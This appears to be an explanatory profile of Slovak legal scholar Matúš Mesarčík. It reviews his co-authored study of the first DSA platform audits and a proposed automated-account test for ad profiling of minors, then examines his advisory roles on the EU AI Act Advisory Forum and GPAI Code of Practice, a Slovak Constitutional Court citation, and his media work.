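The DSA requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. In the 2022 study, Mesarčík and colleagues called such audits "absolutely essential" but worried that the rules on choosing auditors were unclear and that the results would not bind platforms enough. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), by Soľárová, Mesarčík, and Branislav Pecher and Ivan Srba of KInIT, examined what the first auditors had done. It appeared at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction.

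They analysed four audit reports, about 180 pages in all, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The team looked at three duties:

- Platforms must let users change how the system recommends content, and offer an option without profiling.
- They must not show minors advertising based on profiling.
- They must not target advertising by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions.

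Two authors independently read every report. The team then recorded the auditors' methods, evidence and conclusions for each platform and duty, and settled disagreements by discussion.

The auditors had tested the same duty in quite different ways. For recommendations, EY compared YouTube's output before and after a change of settings. On Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the setting existed and that users could reach it easily. KPMG tried to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period, and reported that it could not get enough evidence. TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others positive ones. This is awkward because the platforms choose and pay their auditors, and have little reason to hire one that tests them more strictly.

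The rule on minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta, EY took this to mean the age users state, and Meta shows no advertising at all to users it identifies as minors. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults properly, but gave no method or accuracy figures. The Commission had already opened proceedings, so KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors and did not examine how well TikTok determines age.

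To check targeting based on sensitive data, EY relied on YouTube's list of permitted targeting options and on contracts that make Meta's advertisers responsible for the data they use. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks can detect indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select people with diabetes might still reach many of them by targeting people interested in glucose meters.

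Soľárová and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the auditing standard, which comes from financial reporting. An auditor can check an accounting control once because it usually keeps working, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a single check soon goes out of date.

They propose testing platforms from outside with simulated users, as the 2022 study had also recommended. For advertising to minors, they describe a test with two groups of automated accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. The researchers give each account an interest, such as gaming, beauty or fitness, and spread interests, gender and country evenly across the groups. Each account first searches for and watches videos on its topic. It then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for, say, 20 days, while the researchers record the advertisements. If the minors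 do not see significantly fewer advertisements matching their interests than the adults do, the researchers conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

The paper presents this as an illustration and reports no results from it. The comparison would need changes before a regulator could rely on it. Suppose that 40% of the advertisements shown to adult accounts match their interests, 25% of those shown to minors' accounts do, and 10% would match by chance. The platform could pass because the minors' share is well below the adults', although it is probably still profiling minors. The comparison could also wrongly fail a platform that lawfully shows gaming advertisements next to gaming videos without profiling anyone. A better test would give the minors' accounts different histories, have them all watch the same videos, and check whether their advertisements still differ. It should also include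 accounts that claim to be 18 but behave like children, since many children lie about their age.

The sample is also small, covering only two audit firms and leaving out other large platforms, such as X and Snapchat. The analysis is based on the public versions of the reports, which omit confidential technical annexes, so EY may have had better evidence about YouTube than it published. That does not excuse the missing accuracy figures, because outsiders cannot assess a public audit without them.

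The authors acknowledge that simulated accounts need separate software for each platform, behave less naturally than people do, and produce results that other teams often fail to reproduce. They therefore want regulators to use these tests alongside conventional audits, which can also examine a platform's security, staff and internal procedures.

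## What advisory and public roles does he hold?

According to ITAPA, Mesarčík is a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission and the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. This is his newest and most prominent advisory role. He also took part in preparing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and has advised Slovak public authorities.

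### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The Commission appointed the Forum on 1 June 2026, along with a separate panel of 60 independent experts who focus on general-purpose AI (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. Members serve a two-year term and may serve a second. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The Forum held its first meeting online on 19 June, according to FRA (2026).

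The Forum only advises. It writes opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and it can set up subgroups on particular questions. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for technical standards and when drafting "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if suitable standards are missing.

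This duty to consult fits Mesarčík's research on cybersecurity standards quite well. If the standards bodies failed to deliver a usable standard on protecting training data from tampering, the Commission could draft its own specification. Providers who followed it would be presumed compliant, just as they would under a standard, so a weak specification would leave the data poorly protected. A Forum member could point out the weakness before the Commission adopted the text, but the Commission could still adopt it unchanged.

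The Forum started late. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), and applicants waited more than eight months for the result. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups and researchers complained to the head of the AI Office about the wait and how little they had learned of the process. By the time the Forum first met, EU lawmakers had already reached a political agreement on the 2026 amendments, so its members had no chance to advise on that deal. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the letter, still considers the Forum important. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) describes the Forum as the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society.

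ITAPA calls Mesarčík "Slovakia's sole representative" in the Forum. This is misleading because Forum members represent stakeholder groups, such as academia or small companies, not countries. Slovakia's government has a representative on the AI Board. ITAPA probably means that he is the only member from Slovakia. That is plausible, but ITAPA's conference biography is weak evidence, and KInIT's profile of him does not mention the Forum. The Commission's Register of Commission Expert Groups lists the members and is the right source for checking the claim.

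The register should also show whether he sits in his own name or for an organisation. The call was open to experts from organisations with a record in AI, and Open Future (2026), a digital policy think tank, announced that Zuzanna Warso had joined as its representative. Mesarčík may therefore represent KInIT or Comenius University, but ITAPA does not specify. Under the Commission's general rules for expert groups, someone appointed in a personal capacity must act independently, whereas an organisation chooses its representative and can replace them. If he represents KInIT, its ties to companies that sell or use AI would be relevant to his advice.

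### The GPAI Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people carry out large cyberattacks. The GPAI Code of Practice sets out ways to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

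The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of almost 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. It divided the work among four working groups and appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

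Participants read each draft, sent written comments and could raise points in working group meetings. They had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. Companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, so not all participants had the same access.

KInIT's profile still describes Mesarčík as a member of the Code's "stakeholder expert group", although the drafting ended in 2025. ITAPA says he contributed to the Code's development. Both descriptions fit someone who commented on drafts as one of about a thousand participants, and neither supports a claim that he wrote the Code. His influence is unknown, since neither organisation names his working group or a passage that changed because of him.

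### Advice to the Slovak state

Comenius University Bratislava lists two pieces of legislative work by Mesarčík, both from 2021. He helped prepare and consulted on a constitutional law on budgetary responsibility for the Council for Budget Responsibility, an independent body that monitors Slovakia's public finances. Slovakia had had such a law since 2011, so this work presumably concerned a revision. He did similar work for the Ministry of Investment, Regional Development and Informatization on a law on contributions from EU funds. Parliament passed a law on EU funds in 2022.

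Neither subject is obviously connected to AI, and the university does not describe his part in the drafting. He may have worked on data protection, since an authority that awards grants needs rules for handling applicants' personal data. But his doctorate is in administrative law, so he could equally have advised on procedure.

KInIT says he now advises public authorities, which it does not name, on data protection, AI governance and cybersecurity. He is also a co-investigator on a 2025–2026 EU-funded project to create a competence centre for the regulation of cybersecurity, privacy protection and cybercrime.

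Slovak authorities need advice on AI governance. In 2026 the government proposed a bill on AI and European data regulation, under which a new Digital Integrity Office would supervise AI systems on the market. Slovakia's ombudsman raised fundamental objections in *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii* (2026). In November 2024 the state had named him as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, without telling him beforehand, and the bill did not define his powers. He has no authority over private companies, so he could not investigate a bank whose AI system had unlawfully refused someone a loan. He also asked for more money and specialist staff, because without them he could not carry out the new task in practice.

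KInIT warned in a 2021 position paper that some member states would lack the resources to supervise AI. The ombudsman's complaint suggests that this was true of at least one Slovak authority. KInIT does not name the authorities Mesarčík advises, so it is unclear whether he had any part in the bill.

### The Constitutional Court's citation

Slovakia's Constitutional Court has cited his research, as KInIT claims. It did so in *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021), its ruling of 10 November 2021 on e-kasa, a system that connects Slovak cash registers to the tax administration and sends details of each sale to a central database in real time. A group of 33 members of parliament had argued that the system violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

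The court struck down one part of it, which required shops to send the tax administration any "unique buyer identifier", such as a loyalty card number, that a customer gave before the sale went through. The tax administration argued that the number was not personal data because it could not tell whose number it was. The court replied that the tax administration could find out, for example by asking the shop, and cited *Breyer*, the EU judgment on IP addresses. A customer who used a loyalty card to buy medicine could therefore have left the state a traceable record of the purchase. The state also had no specific purpose for collecting the numbers, only plans for the future, and the court held that such plans cannot justify collecting personal data.

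Shops still have to send their own tax numbers, which the court found reasonable for fighting tax evasion. But the tax administration was also combining the sales data with other databases to rate how risky each business was, and the court found that no law allowed this. If parliament wants such automated ratings, it must authorise them explicitly and provide safeguards. People must be able to learn that a system has assessed them and to challenge its mistakes. The system must also undergo independent checks before and after the state starts using it.

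To explain why these safeguards matter, the court gave two foreign examples of automated assessment without enough oversight: a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020. For the second, it cited page 108 of the textbook by Husovec, Mesarčík and Andraško. After the pandemic forced the UK to cancel school exams that year, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that relied partly on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days of the results.

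The court took a factual example from the textbook but did not adopt a legal argument from it. The book has three authors, and the ruling does not show which one wrote the page.

The ruling also dealt with impact assessments, a subject of Mesarčík's later work. The tax administration admitted that it had not done a data protection impact assessment for e-kasa, and the Constitutional Court held that the GDPR clearly required one. The court also said that when an authority uses automated assessment, its impact assessment must consider the system's overall effect on people's human rights. Two years later, Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavorník argued that ethical analysis helps organisations carry out impact assessments. The ruling makes their argument stronger for Slovak public authorities, because an assessment limited to data security would miss much of what the court requires.

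### UN and OECD reports

KInIT also says that "various reports" by the United Nations and the OECD have included his research, but does not name them. UNESCO, a UN agency, has cited his 2021 survey with Andraško and Hamuľák, which gives some support to the claim about the UN but does not mean that UNESCO adopted a proposal of his. Only KInIT makes the claim about the OECD, and nobody can assess it without the title of a report.

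His academic citations also don't necessarily show legal influence. Comenius University Bratislava lists 14 works that cite the 2022 article on facial recognition in public spaces. About half are on law or politics, including two by the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute on surveillance in public space. The others include a study of technology in the hospitality industry and one on estimating people's age from photographs of their hands.

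### Interviews and debates

Mesarčík has often explained AI regulation to the Slovak public. KInIT's *Matúš Mesarčík in the Media* describes five interviews. In the first, he spoke live on the public broadcaster RTVS after European Parliament committees voted in May 2023 on their position on the AI Act. The presenter asked about AI-generated content and whether the law would deal with all the risks.

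KInIT's summaries of his interviews mostly list topics and include only some of his views. In another RTVS interview he explained why relying too much on AI can cause problems and corrected some common myths about the technology. On the podcast eNkonomika he argued that responsible use of AI needs a set of rules and that authorities to enforce them are also important, which is consistent with the call for stronger oversight in the position paper. He discussed self-driving cars and human supervision of AI on the news channel TA3. On the radio programme *Z prvej ruky* he talked about the risks of AI in education and medicine and its effect on misinformation.

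He has also debated AI regulation with speakers from two business associations and a government ministry. ITAPA's *DISCUSSION "Regulation of AI"* lists him on a panel with Michal Číž of SAPIE, Tomáš Jucha of the American Chamber of Commerce and Juraj Čorba, who works on AI at the investment and informatization ministry. Mesarčík was the only speaker representing a research institute. ITAPA gives no date, but the debate probably took place between 2021 and 2024, because ITAPA describes Mesarčík as an assistant professor and says Čorba has worked at the ministry since 2021. ITAPA has not published a summary of the debate.
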